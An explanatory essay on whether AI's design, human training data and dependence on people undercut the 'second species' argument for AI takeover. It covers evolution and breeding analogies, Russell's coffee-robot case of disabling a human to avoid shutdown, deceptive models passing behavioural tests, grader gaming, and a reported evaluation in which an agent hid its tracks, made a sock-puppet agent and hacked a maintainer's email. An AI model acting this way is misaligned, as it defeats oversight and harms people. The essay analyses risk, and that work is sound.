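# How AI's design, human training data and dependence on people set it apart from the emergence of humans

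## The comparison with early humans and three ways AI differs

The species-displacement argument, also called the second species argument or the gorilla problem, compares AI with early humans to argue that advanced AI could endanger humanity. Humans now control the fate of gorillas and chimpanzees, mostly because of human mental abilities, and AI that surpasses those abilities might one day control the fate of humans. Critics answer that apes did not make humans, whereas people build AI on purpose, train it largely on human writing, and supply the electricity, chips and labour that keep it running. Researchers disagree about whether these three differences invalidate the comparison, leave it intact, or change which failures to expect.

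### The argument and its sources

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, wrote one of the more careful versions. Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, starts from the observation that intelligence lets humans coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology, and so control the world more than any other species does. AI will eventually be better than people at the tasks that give them this control. If it does not want to obey them, humanity could end up as only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. Ngo splits the argument into four premises:

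1. People will build AIs much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
3. Their goals will conflict with human goals and aim at outcomes that people would not want.
4. The development of such AIs would lead to their gaining control of humanity's future.

Ngo claims only that all this has a significant chance of happening unless people make a concerted effort to prevent it. He is most confident in the first premise, then the fourth, third and second, taking each as conditional on the ones before it. The second and third premises are about goals, and he concedes that his case for them may rely too heavily on treating AI as if it were human. He also points out that humans succeeded because of their relentless drive to survive and thrive as well as their intelligence, and that without this drive they "wouldn't have gotten anywhere".

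The gorilla comparison comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, author of *Human Compatible* (2019), probably the best-known book on the problem of controlling AI. In a passage that *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) quotes, he writes that around ten million years ago the gorilla's ancestors created ("accidentally, to be sure") the lineage leading to modern humans, and that gorillas now have essentially no future except the one humans allow.

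The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the shortest version of the argument in *Gentleness and the artificial Other* (2024). It has one premise, that AIs would be like a second advanced species more powerful than humans, and the conclusion "That's scary." Carlsmith calls this "very far from airtight logic" and uses it as an intuition pump, a quick picture that makes a thought vivid. In a footnote, he says that with more time he might add that if superintelligent AIs end up with goals that conflict with human interests, people won't be able to stop them. The argument depends mostly on that "if", because a more capable species is no threat if its goals never conflict with human interests, and the short version doesn't show that they would.

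Some objections to the argument do not depend on how AI comes into being. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (2024) lists several. Elephants are far more intelligent than beetles but have not obviously dominated them. Powerful countries arguably control weaker ones without wiping them out. Human dominance may owe less to individual brains than to the ability to store and pass on information through culture. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, adds that a single human without help or education would plausibly fare worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. These objections show that raw intelligence is not enough for dominance. They offer less reassurance about AI, because AI agents could also form groups and use and invent technology, as Carlsmith notes, and so could draw on the culture that people have already built up.

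### What the apes did not do

No ape or hominin designed humans. The lineage that led to modern humans separated from those of the other great apes millions of years ago. Other apes and hominins were in control before humans emerged, as people are in the AI case, but they did not choose which early humans would have children. They also had no language or store of knowledge to pass on to early humans. Early humans found their own food and raised their own young, so by the time they had become dangerous, the other apes had nothing to withhold from them.

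AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (2024) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom asking in 2015 why the chimpanzees or the Neanderthals had not "flicked the off switch to humanity". Bostrom's answer is that humans are an intelligent adversary that can anticipate threats and plan around them. Another answer is that chimpanzees never had an off switch for humans, whereas people do have off switches for AI, at least for now. Bostrom worries that a superintelligent agent would be much better than humans are at planning around these switches.

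Some versions of the argument are worded as if apes had made humans, the way people make AI. A slide in Russell's talk *AI: The Story So Far* reads "Are gorillas glad they created humans?" Under a photograph of an orangutan using a stick, *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, from AI Impacts, asks whether orangutans should have felt safe inventing humans, had they had the choice. When a blogger criticised this wording in *The Best Lay Argument is not a Simple English Yud Essay*, one reader defended it as a direct way to get people thinking about what they may be inventing. Another reader objected that orangutans did not invent humans, and claimed that the evolution of humans from other apes provides roughly zero bits of evidence about how AI will turn out.

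The retort has force, and proponents of the argument grant much of it. Carlsmith wrote in 2021 that chimpanzees did not deliberately steer human evolution, while people will be able to control many aspects of how AI comes about. He makes the same concession in a later essay about the related image of aliens on their way to Earth, noting that in this case "we get to build the aliens". Russell, who also uses the alien image, says that AI is "something over which we have some say".

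How much say depends on how developers make these systems. A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Training begins with random values. In pretraining, the network processes an enormous body of mostly human text and predicts each next token, which is a word or a piece of one. A quantity called the loss measures the error, and it is high when the network gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. Gradient descent is the method that brings the loss down. For every adjustable number, the computer works out whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. It then moves all the numbers slightly in the direction that lowers it:

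θ_new = θ_old − η∇L(θ_old)

Here θ stands for the adjustable numbers, L for the loss, ∇L for the list of slopes and η for the step size. After very many such steps, the network predicts human text well.

Next, in post-training, developers train the model further on examples of good answers, and with rewards that make high-scoring behaviour more likely, until it acts as an assistant or gets better at some skill. They often add a penalty for diverging from the pretrained model. *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue about AI between an optimist and a pessimist, notes that this penalty becomes enormous for outputs the pretrained model would almost never produce.

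All three differences show up in this process. People design the AI by picking the data, the loss and the rewards, and by deciding which models to release. The network learns mostly from human text. The whole process depends on data centres that people build, power and repair.

### Two comparisons with evolution

Writers on AI risk use human evolution in two ways. One is a species comparison, in which people correspond to the apes, and the objection that "orangutans did not invent humans" applies only to this use. The other is a training analogy that compares people to natural selection, which did shape humans.

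| | Species comparison | Training analogy |
|---|---|---|
| People correspond to | other apes and hominins | natural selection |
| AI corresponds to | humans | humans |
| Did the one shape the other? | no | yes |
| The worrying outcome | apes lost control of their future | humans pursue things other than what selection favoured |

Natural selection favours inclusive genetic fitness, which is success in passing on one's genes, both directly and through relatives. In a 2021 report, Carlsmith points out that someone who ran a process like evolution to get creatures devoted to spreading their own genes would be disappointed with humans. Humans want to avoid injury, have sex and gain status, all of which correlated with passing on genes in the past, and they still want these things when the correlation fails. For example, they use contraception, or stay childless to further their careers. Carlsmith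 suggests that selection might produce such substitute goals because a taste for sex or an aversion to pain is much simpler than a mind that represents "passing on my genes" and takes it as a goal. Such a mind is hard to evolve, and for nearly all of history humans did not have the concept of a gene.

The pattern also appears outside biology. Carlsmith describes an experiment by Ackley and Littman, who evolved simulated agents in a world where trees gave shelter from predators. The agents became so strongly attracted to trees that, past reproductive age, they would starve to death rather than leave them. He also gives a hypothetical case in which a developer uses gradient descent to train a system to reach the exit of a maze, and a green arrow marks the exit in every training maze. The system may learn to find green arrows instead, even though the developer chose exactly the right measure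 of success. Nobody could tell the difference in training, but in a maze with the arrow somewhere else, the system would go to the arrow.

The objection that people design AI weakens the comparison with early humans, but it leads to another comparison, between AI training and evolution. Human design is reassuring only if training steers AI better than evolution steered humans.

There are decent reasons to think AI's design sets it apart from the emergence of humans. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that natural selection has no goals and never acts on a brain directly. It shapes a genome, which then has to build a brain in whatever environment the organism meets, and no genome could reliably specify a highly abstract goal that way. Training, by contrast, adjusts the network itself. The optimist in *The Standard Analogy* makes a related point about feedback. Fitness measures only which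 genes spread, not why, so the drives that evolve depend on many accidents of the environment. A developer can supply billions of examples of the wanted output, which leaves much less room for odd solutions. Selective breeding, where people choose the parents, may be a closer model of what developers do than natural selection is.

The pessimist in the dialogue replies that such training selects for behaviour that seems good to the people watching. Early humans, too, would have looked as if they were trying to spread their genes, until contraception became available. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superhuman AI built with current methods to be fatal, emphasise this comparison.

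The analogy cannot show how far an AI's goals will differ from what it was trained for. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* accepts only the weakest conclusion from it, that a process that selects for some criterion can produce something whose goals differ from that criterion. That seems right, and it shows that design alone does not guarantee the intended goals. For any stronger conclusion, direct evidence about trained models ought to outweigh the analogy. The post compares relying on evolution today to estimating the casualties of a particular war from the average for all wars when reports from that war are already available.

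### A test for any difference

AI differs from early humans in many ways, but a difference matters to the species-displacement argument only if it changes the capability gap between the newcomer and the incumbents, the newcomer's goals, or the incumbents' leverage, meaning what they can still do to restrain or refuse the newcomer. These three factors roughly match Ngo's premises. His first premise is about the gap, and his second and third are about goals. His fourth is partly about leverage, since he says it depends on factors such as how transparent AI systems are, how tightly people constrain them in use, and how well people cooperate politically. Carlsmith divides the practical problem in much the same way, into controlling an AI's capabilities, its objectives and its circumstances.

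The test also identifies differences that tend to widen the gap. For instance, AI runs on computer chips instead of brains, and by Carlsmith's figures, a modern chip's clock ticks about ten million times faster than a neuron can fire.

Design mainly affects goals, because developers choose what to train for, but it can also affect the other two. Developers could keep the gap small by building narrow systems, such as one skilled at a particular kind of science and useless at hacking or persuasion. Carlsmith considers this option but expects strong incentives to push capabilities up anyway.

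Human data is also relevant to an AI's goals. A model trained on a great deal of human writing can be expected to understand what people mean by words like "helpful" or "obedient". Carlsmith cautions that understanding a goal is different from pursuing it for its own sake, and that a capable AI would need the understanding in any case. Apes gave early humans neither the understanding nor the motivation, so the human precedent doesn't show how often understanding a goal leads to pursuing it.

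People have leverage over AI partly because it depends on them. Carlsmith gives the example of Bob, a contractor who wants money for himself. His employer can hire him safely without sharing his goals, because she pays him for the work, keeps him away from the company bank account, and relies on the law to deter theft. If Bob were much better at hacking or at avoiding detection, those arrangements might fail without her noticing. People's leverage over AI likewise shrinks as the capability gap grows, and it could vanish if AI became able to maintain and expand itself without human labour. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of opinions about AI risk, found six speakers who fear displacement and reason that AI will become a successor species. Their reasoning includes a step in which humans no longer play any necessary role and AI systems can replicate and operate on their own.

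Even if people design an AI, train it on their writing and supply its electricity, it may still be far more capable than they are. The claim of "zero bits" therefore seems too strong. How humans came by their goals is weak evidence of what AI will want, but the human case is still evidence of how much power a large advantage in thinking, technology and coordination can bring. Even that evidence has limits. Some people also use the evolutionary record to predict a sudden leap in AI abilities, but *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* argues that the human leap had causes specific to evolution.

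### Once, or thirty times

Humans emerged once, but developers build AI repeatedly, which gives people many chances to lose control and many chances to learn. The apes had no such chance to learn. A calculation with hypothetical numbers can show how much depends on this learning.

Suppose that 30 generations of AI models arrive one after another, and that each carries an independent 2% chance of an irreversible loss of human control. The chance of getting through any one generation is 0.98. The chance of getting through all of them is 0.98 multiplied by itself 30 times, or about 0.55, so the total risk is

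1 − 0.98^30 ≈ 0.45

or about 45%. A risk that might look tolerable each time comes close to a coin flip.

If people learn from each generation's failures, which do harm but stop short of disaster, and each generation's risk is a tenth lower than the last, the total over 30 generations drops to about 17.5%. It would stay below 19% however many more followed. We can just as easily imagine that each model is more capable and harder to check than the one before, and that the risk grows by a twentieth each time. The thirtieth generation would then have a risk of a little over 8%, and the total would reach about 74%.

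Independence is a strong assumption as well, because the generations may share the same flaws. Say there is an even chance that developers' methods are sound, with no risk at all, or flawed, with a 4% risk per generation. The first generation still carries a 2% risk on average, but the total risk over 30 generations is now about 35%. Under this assumption, a run of safe generations is evidence that the methods are sound, but ten of them lower the probability that the methods are flawed only from 50% to about 40%.

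Two theoretical papers suggest ways the learning could go wrong. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) models AIs that design their own successors while people decide which ones get resources. If deceiving the human evaluators brings an AI resources beyond what its real abilities earn, selection favours deception along with ability. A clean record would then be weaker evidence of safety with every generation. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), people can keep AI aligned over many generations, even when this somewhat reduces the AI's own replication, by directing rewards and restoration to the AI instances that serve them. This stops working if people direct the help too inaccurately, or if AI becomes good enough at restoring itself. Neither model gives probabilities for these outcomes. But if the second is roughly right, the risk per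 generation might stay low for a long time and then rise sharply once AI no longer needs people to restore it. A long safe record from before that point would give little warning of the rise.

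## The case that AI is bred by people and has no evolved drive to dominate

Early humans took over the world partly because they were intelligent and partly because they wanted so much. Ngo conceded this about his own version of the species-displacement argument, and critics have used the point to object that AI may become intelligent without developing such desires. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI pioneer Yann LeCun presented this objection to a general audience in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in 2019. They define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, which means the goal itself has to come from somewhere else. In animals, they argue, natural selection wired instincts for survival and reproduction into even the simplest nervous systems. AI didn't go through natural selection and never needed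 a survival instinct, so its intelligence can "serve whatever goals we set for it".

Zador and LeCun suspect that people connect intelligence with dominance because of the animals they descend from. Among primates, who are often violent, intelligence was the key to social rank. Female Asian elephants are also very intelligent, yet they live in cooperative groups with no clear dominance hierarchy, while the males fight over mates. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance. Zador and LeCun infer that the urge to dominate is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence. A handful of species is weak evidence for that, but it is enough to support the more modest claim that an intelligent animal need not want to dominate others.

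A lack of any drive to dominate would answer only part of the species-displacement argument. Humans endangered gorillas by hunting them and clearing their forests, mostly for reasons unrelated to outranking them. A newcomer can ruin those already there just by needing the same land or energy, so AI with no interest in dominance could still be dangerous if it had other reasons to gather resources and stop people from interfering.

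### Reasons to survive without an instinct

According to the thesis of instrumental convergence, AI would have such reasons. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that a capable AI with nearly any goal has reason to protect and improve itself and to acquire resources, because all of these help it achieve the goal. Bostrom developed the idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich quote Omohundro's prediction that AIs will have "a strong drive toward self-preservation" unless their makers explicitly build them otherwise. The neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton was still making this kind of argument in September 2026, when he warned that AI "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people", as Ma (2026) reports in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*.

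When LeCun shared the 2019 essay online, several well-known researchers argued with him in the comments. Pace preserved the exchange in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Russell described a toy problem in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A nearby human has some chance, however small, of switching the robot off before it finishes, and the robot can press a button that switches off the human. Russell pointed out that the best plan for fetching coffee includes pressing the button, even though the robot has no hatred, built-in emotions or survival instinct.

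The arithmetic takes two lines. Let the coffee be worth 1, let p be the chance that the human switches the robot off, and suppose that pressing the button costs nothing. The robot's expected reward is

1 − p if it leaves the human alone, and
1 if it presses the button first.

Pressing scores higher whenever p is above zero. Even if the human interferes only once in a hundred trips, the robot presses, because pressing scores 1 and not pressing scores 0.99.

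LeCun replied that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguard terms. In the toy problem, a safeguard term is a penalty, k, for pressing the button. The expected value of pressing is then 1 − k, and the robot leaves the human alone whenever k is larger than p. Since p can't exceed 1, a penalty of 10 is always enough. LeCun is right that designers can easily remove this result.

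The penalty is easy to add because the designers know about the button. If the robot could also lock the human in the kitchen, or talk him into going home, the penalty would not apply, and the expected reward would return to 1. LeCun answered that competent designers would include a way to add new terms to the objective after they see unforeseen bad behaviour, much as education and laws keep adjusting what people aim for. That works as long as the machine allows the change. But a robot that pursues only its present objective would expect to achieve less of it after the change, so the reasoning that led it to the button also gives it a motive to block the update.

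He made three other points. Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no further reason to preserve itself, and people can turn it off. Even a superintelligent machine has a body and physical needs, which leave it open to attack, just as a virus can kill a person far more intelligent than itself. And a second machine, built only to neutralise the dangerous one, would win if it had similar resources. The first point applies only to tasks that end. Elliot Olds, who had opened that part of the discussion, was worried about an AI with the open-ended goal of making as much money as possible on the stock market. The other two points are about ways to defeat a hostile AI, and would matter only if the attempt to give it safe goals had failed.

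Russell called his example "a simple mathematical observation", and the mathematics is beyond dispute, but it is less certain how far it applies to trained models. The robot in the example has one fixed reward, sees every consequence of its actions and plans perfectly. A neural network trained on text and then on ratings may contain nothing as well defined as that reward. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry (2025) finds talk of AI "goals" misleading altogether and notes that an intelligent system might have no aims and sit idle. Commercial pressure makes that less likely, though, because customers pay for agents that finish long tasks.

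The exchange also shows how an instrumental reason differs from an instinct. A frightened animal struggles whether or not struggling serves a purpose. An AI with only instrumental reasons to survive would lose them whenever shutdown served its goal better. If its goal were to do what its operators want, it would comply with their request to shut down. So an AI without a survival instinct might be safe, provided that developers can give it the right goal and preserve that goal as the AI becomes more capable. People have been doing something similar with animals for thousands of years.

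### AI as a bred animal

Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and helped invent the method of training models on people's ratings of their answers, compared AI training to animal breeding in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a long reply to Yudkowsky. He considers natural selection "a relatively weak analogy" for training, mainly because people can shape training deliberately. He thinks breeding is a better analogy and that it points to a different and much more tentative conclusion.

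Christiano imagines a programme that breeds humans for friendliness and corrigibility, meaning a willingness to accept correction from those in charge. He expects that these humans would quite likely be friendly and corrigible across the range of things that humans do now. If the smartest of the currently friendly humans kept running the programme, and ran it carefully, he thinks it might break down only at a level "very far beyond current human abilities".

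Both are guesses about an experiment that nobody has run or should run. The added condition matters a lot because it means that the breeders improve along with the bred. Each generation of friendly humans would choose the next, so the people doing the checking would never be far behind the people they checked. The equivalent in AI development is to have trusted models help train and test their slightly more capable successors. This also brings a risk that ordinary breeding lacks, because a generation that only seemed friendly would be in charge of choosing every generation after it.

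Christiano does not expect AI systems to jump suddenly from low to high intelligence. In the same essay, he argues that no foreseeable way of building AI requires safe behaviour to carry over across such a jump. Developers can keep training systems as their intelligence gradually rises. Humans went from stone tools to contraception without such supervision, and natural selection had no chance to correct them along the way.

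In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), alignment researcher Quintin Pope points out that developers choose both an AI's training data and the reward for each of its actions on that data. Evolution could not control either for humans. It shaped a few simple reward circuits in the brain, so that sugar tastes good and injury hurts, but each person learns from whatever they happen to encounter, with nobody checking the rewards.

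If the brain's reward circuits rewarded the wrong thing, evolution could not relabel the experience. It could only change the circuits slightly in the next generation. Ice cream is the standard example. Our ancestors never encountered it, but on Pope's account, people came to like it because their circuits rewarded them for eating it, in effect training them to like it. Pope argues that developers who don't want an AI to acquire some taste can avoid rewarding the AI for indulging it.

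If Pope is right, the usual evolutionary story shows what happens when nobody supervises the learner, whereas AI developers do supervise. In an earlier interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Christiano said evolution can be treated either as a training run that produced humans or as the designer of a learning algorithm that then runs for a human lifetime. He uses both analogies but finds that "neither analogy is that great". Pope's argument relies on the analogy of evolution as a designer.

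The argument that people breed AI has at least two difficulties. Choosing the rewards helps only to the extent that developers can tell good actions from bad ones, and models have already learned to earn high scores without doing what the score was meant to measure. Developers' control also weakens after training, when the model meets situations they didn't choose. An agent working in a company's computer systems is a little like the first humans to eat ice cream, whose tastes had evolved before it existed.

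Dog breeders have an advantage over AI developers because they start with an animal whose needs and habits people have known for millennia, and they change it a little at a time. Training starts with random numbers and produces a system unlike any that existed before. But training is more precise, because gradient descent adjusts every number in the network directly, while a breeder has to wait for a useful litter. It's hard to say whether the familiarity of breeding or the precision of training matters more for safety.

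### Competition as natural selection

Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, doubts that people will stay in control of the breeding. In 2023 he argued that natural selection will act on AI after all, through competition between companies and between armies. His starting point is a set of three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin. Wherever they hold, evolution by natural selection takes place:

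1. Individuals in a population differ.
2. They pass some of their differences on.
3. Some variants survive and multiply more than others.

AI models have no genes, but they differ from one another, new models inherit designs and data from old ones, and successful models spread while others disappear.

Hendrycks then argues that selfish traits would spread among AIs even if nobody wanted them to. Companies and governments will adopt the most effective agents they can get, because their rivals will. An agent with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one with the rule "never break the law", so it will tend to get better results. An AI that has become part of a firm's daily operations is harder to remove than one that stands apart, so it is more likely to stay in use. And while a human generation takes decades, AI could go through many generations in a very short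 time, giving selection many chances to act.

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but argue that little follows from this because the conditions are so easy to meet. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith treats natural selection as a matter of degree, and places evolving populations in a space with several dimensions, such as how faithfully traits are copied and how far success depends on an individual's own features. Typical biological evolution lies in one corner of that space. Empires, which grow and conquer but don't have offspring in any clear sense, lie far from that corner, as do most computer viruses, which spread without mutating.

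AI development differs from animal evolution in several ways. Companies borrow ideas from their rivals, so an AI system can inherit features from many lineages, whereas animals inherit only from their parents. Engineers can also redesign a system from scratch, with some idea of what the changes will do. Boudry and Friederich put the most weight on the fact that intelligent people do the selecting. Lewontin's conditions don't capture this difference, since wild wolves and bred spaniels meet them equally well. Whether breeding counts as "natural selection" is a dispute about words, but who or what does the selecting matters because blind selection tends to make animals selfish, and breeders can select for the opposite.

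Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. By this standard, dogs are domesticated, but house cats only partly are, since most of them choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich argue that current AI is domesticated too. People decided which models to build, release and withdraw, and GPT-5 did not emerge from GPT-4 competing with other models in the wild. People also have good reason to weed out systems that show signs of deceit or power-seeking.

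Boudry and Friederich, who argue against Hendrycks, use "selfish" in a somewhat different sense from him. For them, an AI is selfish if its own continued existence is among its unconditional goals, whatever its designers want. Hendrycks counts any behaviour that spreads a system at others' expense, intended or not. An assistant that flatters its users and is a nuisance to replace could be selfish in his sense even if its makers controlled every copy. Boudry and Friederich consider a similar idea about spaniels, that their genes manipulate breeders with floppy ears, and find the description gratuitous. They are surely right about spaniels, but it would be less gratuitous to describe a product as manipulative if it could talk its owners out of replacing it.

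Boudry and Friederich also reject the idea that competition always rewards danger. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers, regulators and courts punish crashes. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am and contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, contrary to early predictions. They admit that AI may be harder to regulate than either, since it has far more uses and its makers understand its workings less well. Breeders also managed without such understanding, but Boudry and Friederich mention that potato growers often ended up with poisonous varieties. Poisonous potatoes soon make people ill, whereas a model with a hidden fault may pass every check for a long time.

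Their answer to the problem of deception seems weaker. A model that understood how people were selecting it might hide the traits they were selecting against. Boudry and Friederich agree that a selfish agent would do this, but object that the argument assumes the selfishness it is meant to explain. Their objection holds for the Darwinian story they are criticising, in which selfishness builds up gradually over generations, but not for deception in general. A model with any goal that its developers would remove has a reason to hide that goal, just as Russell's robot has a reason to press the button. Boudry and Friederich leave instrumental convergence outside the scope of their paper, so their argument covers fewer dangers than its reassuring tone might suggest.

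Boudry and Friederich make two large concessions. The first is that domesticated animals can be dangerous. People have bred some fighting dogs for aggression, and the American Bully XL can threaten even its owner. An army that selected AI for lethality would also be domesticating it in the technical sense. The second is that blind selection could return if AI systems became feral, copying themselves without supervision and competing for money and computing time. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that the result could gravely endanger human societies. Intelligent feral systems might instead plan their own development, in which case selection would be neither blind nor done by people.

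Boudry says that writing the paper changed both his views and Friederich's. Friederich, the more worried of the two, now worries less about evolution producing selfish AI but still worries about other disasters. Boudry now takes the evolutionary scenarios more seriously. Both think a lot depends on whether people keep control of AI's reproduction, and the way AI came about doesn't guarantee that they will.

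### Foxes and dogs

The best-known attempt to breed friendliness from scratch began in Siberia in 1959, when the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev started selecting farmed silver foxes for tameness. He began with 30 males and 100 females, most of them from a fur farm in Estonia. His colleague Lyudmila Trut, who later ran the project, described its first forty years in a 1999 paper, *Early Canid Domestication: The Farm-Fox Experiment*.

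Experimenters chose which foxes to breed by testing how they responded to people. Every month, an experimenter offered each pup food by hand while trying to stroke it, starting when the pup was one month old and ending when it was six or seven months old. The lowest grade went to foxes that fled or bit, the next to those that tolerated handling but showed no friendliness, and a higher one to those that wagged their tails and whined at the experimenters. Usually no more than 4 or 5% of the males and about 20% of the females went on to breed. The staff did not train the foxes and kept their contact with people brief, so that any change would come from breeding.

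By the sixth generation, the researchers had to add a new top grade, the "domesticated elite", for foxes that whimpered for attention and licked people as dogs do. Elite foxes made up 18% of pups in the tenth generation, 35% in the twentieth, and 70 to 80% by the time Trut wrote, after 30 to 35 generations. Selection also lowered the level of stress hormones in the foxes' blood. After 12 generations it was only slightly more than half that of a control group, and after 28 to 30 generations it had halved again. Researchers at the same institute later successfully bred another line for aggression towards people.

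Kathryn Lord and colleagues traced the experiment's founding foxes to fur farms in eastern Canada, where farmers had been breeding foxes since the late nineteenth century. In *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (2020), they showed that some of the traits the experiment had made famous, such as spotted coats, existed on those farms decades before Belyaev began. They mainly disputed the idea that selecting for tameness alone also produces floppy ears and patchy fur. Their criticism doesn't undermine the rise in the share of elite pups. But Trut herself had written that the founders were tamer than wild foxes, so the rise doesn't show how quickly anyone could tame a wild animal.

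The fox experiment gives some reason for optimism about AI, because people who knew nothing about the genes involved picked a behaviour, selected for it consistently and got it within a few decades. But after more than 30 generations of selection that rejected about 95% of males, a fifth or more of the foxes still fell short of the top grade. That hardly matters on a fox farm, but a similar shortfall would be serious in a powerful AI that a developer had copied a million times.

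People have used the same method on dogs for much longer, and on the whole it has worked, though dogs still bite, disobey and resist going to the vet. Boudry observes that cattle and pigs still fight at slaughter after thousands of years of domestication. Breeders have never quite removed their instinct for self-preservation. He compares them with a cow in a Douglas Adams novel that cheerfully recommends cuts of its own body to diners, and suggests that AI developers should aim for about that level of submission, at least when it comes to being switched off. This might be easier with AI than with cattle, because AI has no instincts from a wild ancestor to breed out, although its training text is full of people who strongly want to live.

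### What a breeder can see

In a passage from *On the Origin of Species* that Boudry and Friederich quote, Darwin noted a limit to breeding that applies directly to AI. He wrote that "Man can act only on external and visible characters", whereas nature acts on every internal organ. A breeder who wants a friendly animal has to choose among animals that behave in a friendly way.

Selecting on visible behaviour is usually good enough. The Siberian researchers selected foxes only on how they behaved, yet the foxes' stress hormones also fell, so the selection changed more than behaviour. But the method works because, in foxes, friendly behaviour and a friendly disposition nearly always go together. A fox doesn't know what the test is for, so its reaction to the hand reflects whether it is afraid.

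Some invented numbers show what happens when a system's behaviour doesn't match its motives. Suppose that 1,000 candidate systems include 600 that are openly hostile, 380 that are friendly and 20 that are hostile but behave well whenever someone is checking. A test of visible behaviour removes the 600. The 20 pretenders are now 5% of the remaining 400, up from 2% of the original group. Repeating the test removes none of them, since every remaining system passes it. But suppose the developers can also set traps in which the candidates believe nobody is watching, and each trap catches half of the remaining pretenders. After five traps, fewer than one pretender is left on average, among 380 friendly systems.

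The method therefore depends on whether the traps fool the candidates. In November 2026, Christiano said in Toronto that AI systems "can become aware that they are being tested" and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). If models improve at spotting traps faster than developers improve at building them, the five traps in the example might not catch any models.

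Gradient descent adjusts a single network instead of selecting from a population, but it has the same limit as breeding because it responds to the network's outputs. Christiano acknowledged this in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, alongside his more hopeful remarks about breeding. Past some level of capability, he wrote, a very wide range of motivations would produce good behaviour in training, because behaving well there helps an AI preserve its influence over the world. He also thinks that a system learns an accurate picture of its surroundings more reliably than it learns a habit such as being generally nice. But he expects researchers to be able to study deceptive behaviour before it becomes catastrophic, which fox breeders had no chance to do.

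The comparison with breeding is also limited because no breeder has ever tested how an animal behaves when it could overpower everyone around it. Experimenters tested the foxes one at a time, mostly in cages, and the worst a fox could do was bite. Dogs have lived with people for many thousands of years, but no dog has had the means to take control from them. People have occasionally been in that position, and quite a few generals in history were loyal only until they had a real chance to seize the government.

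Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, uses the term "dangerous inputs" for situations in which an AI could go rogue and succeed. Developers can't safely collect examples of these, because they might not recover from a single bad result. They have to train and test the AI where rebellion would fail, make sure that it isn't faking good behaviour there, and learn enough about how its behaviour carries over to new situations to trust it where rebellion would work. Christiano's picture of gradual training makes the step between those two kinds of situation smaller, because each model would be only somewhat more powerful than the last one that people had checked. But it doesn't remove the step, because at some point a model will be able to rebel successfully for the first time, and every earlier test will have taken place under different conditions.

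### Christiano's warning in 2026

Four years after he proposed the breeding analogy, Christiano gave three public lectures in Toronto, in a series that Hinton hosts. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he opened by saying he sees "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would control what happens on Earth, as humans do today, and that a person trying to stop them would be as ineffective as a person trying to stop the US military. If development continues as fast as possible, he puts the chance at "something like a coin flip". He hopes governments will slow it down, but thinks the risk would still be exceptionally high if they did.

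A few days later, in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano said that the risk of a takeover over the next year is closer to 10% than 1%, and significantly higher than 10% if developers continue without precautions that slow them down. He also sees about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year on the current course. These are one expert's judgements, not results from a model that others could check. They carry some weight because he has long argued against Yudkowsky's more confident pessimism and helped to invent one of the main methods for making models behave as intended.

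*'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Christiano and Hinton are concerned because training on human ratings rewards an AI for getting a high score rather than teaching it to want to help people. As models become more complex, they learn to game the grading. Christiano's example came from a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute earlier in 2026. A Claude agent working on a challenge had posted malicious code on the software site GitHub, and human maintainers stood in its way. The agent covered its tracks, created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user to vouch for the code, and hacked a maintainer's email. Nobody had bred the agent to dominate anyone, but the maintainers were an obstacle to its task, much like the human in Russell's coffee problem.

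The warning is compatible with what Christiano wrote in 2022. He imagined careful breeders who selected for friendliness itself and kept checking as their subjects grew more capable. Developers who reward high scores are selecting for something else, and doing so in a hurry. According to Patel's summary, Christiano thinks better graders and fixes for gamed rewards should help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

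## The case that human text gives AI human concepts and values

Before developers begin to shape its behaviour, a language model has already processed an enormous number of passages in which people tell the truth, break promises, help strangers and argue about what is right. Some researchers see this as a major reason to expect AI to turn out differently from early humans, because developers can train a model towards ideas it already has. Belyaev's foxes, by contrast, could become tame but had no concept of tameness for a breeder to work with.

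### Concepts that arrive before goals

The argument has five steps:

1. It is easier to make a mind care about something if the mind already has a concept of it.
2. Humans had no concept of inclusive genetic fitness until very recently (the biologist W. D. Hamilton defined it in 1964), so natural selection could not make them want it directly.
3. A model needs concepts such as honesty, harm and helpfulness to predict human writing well, so it acquires them in pretraining.
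4. Post-training comes later, and can attach the model's behaviour to these concepts.
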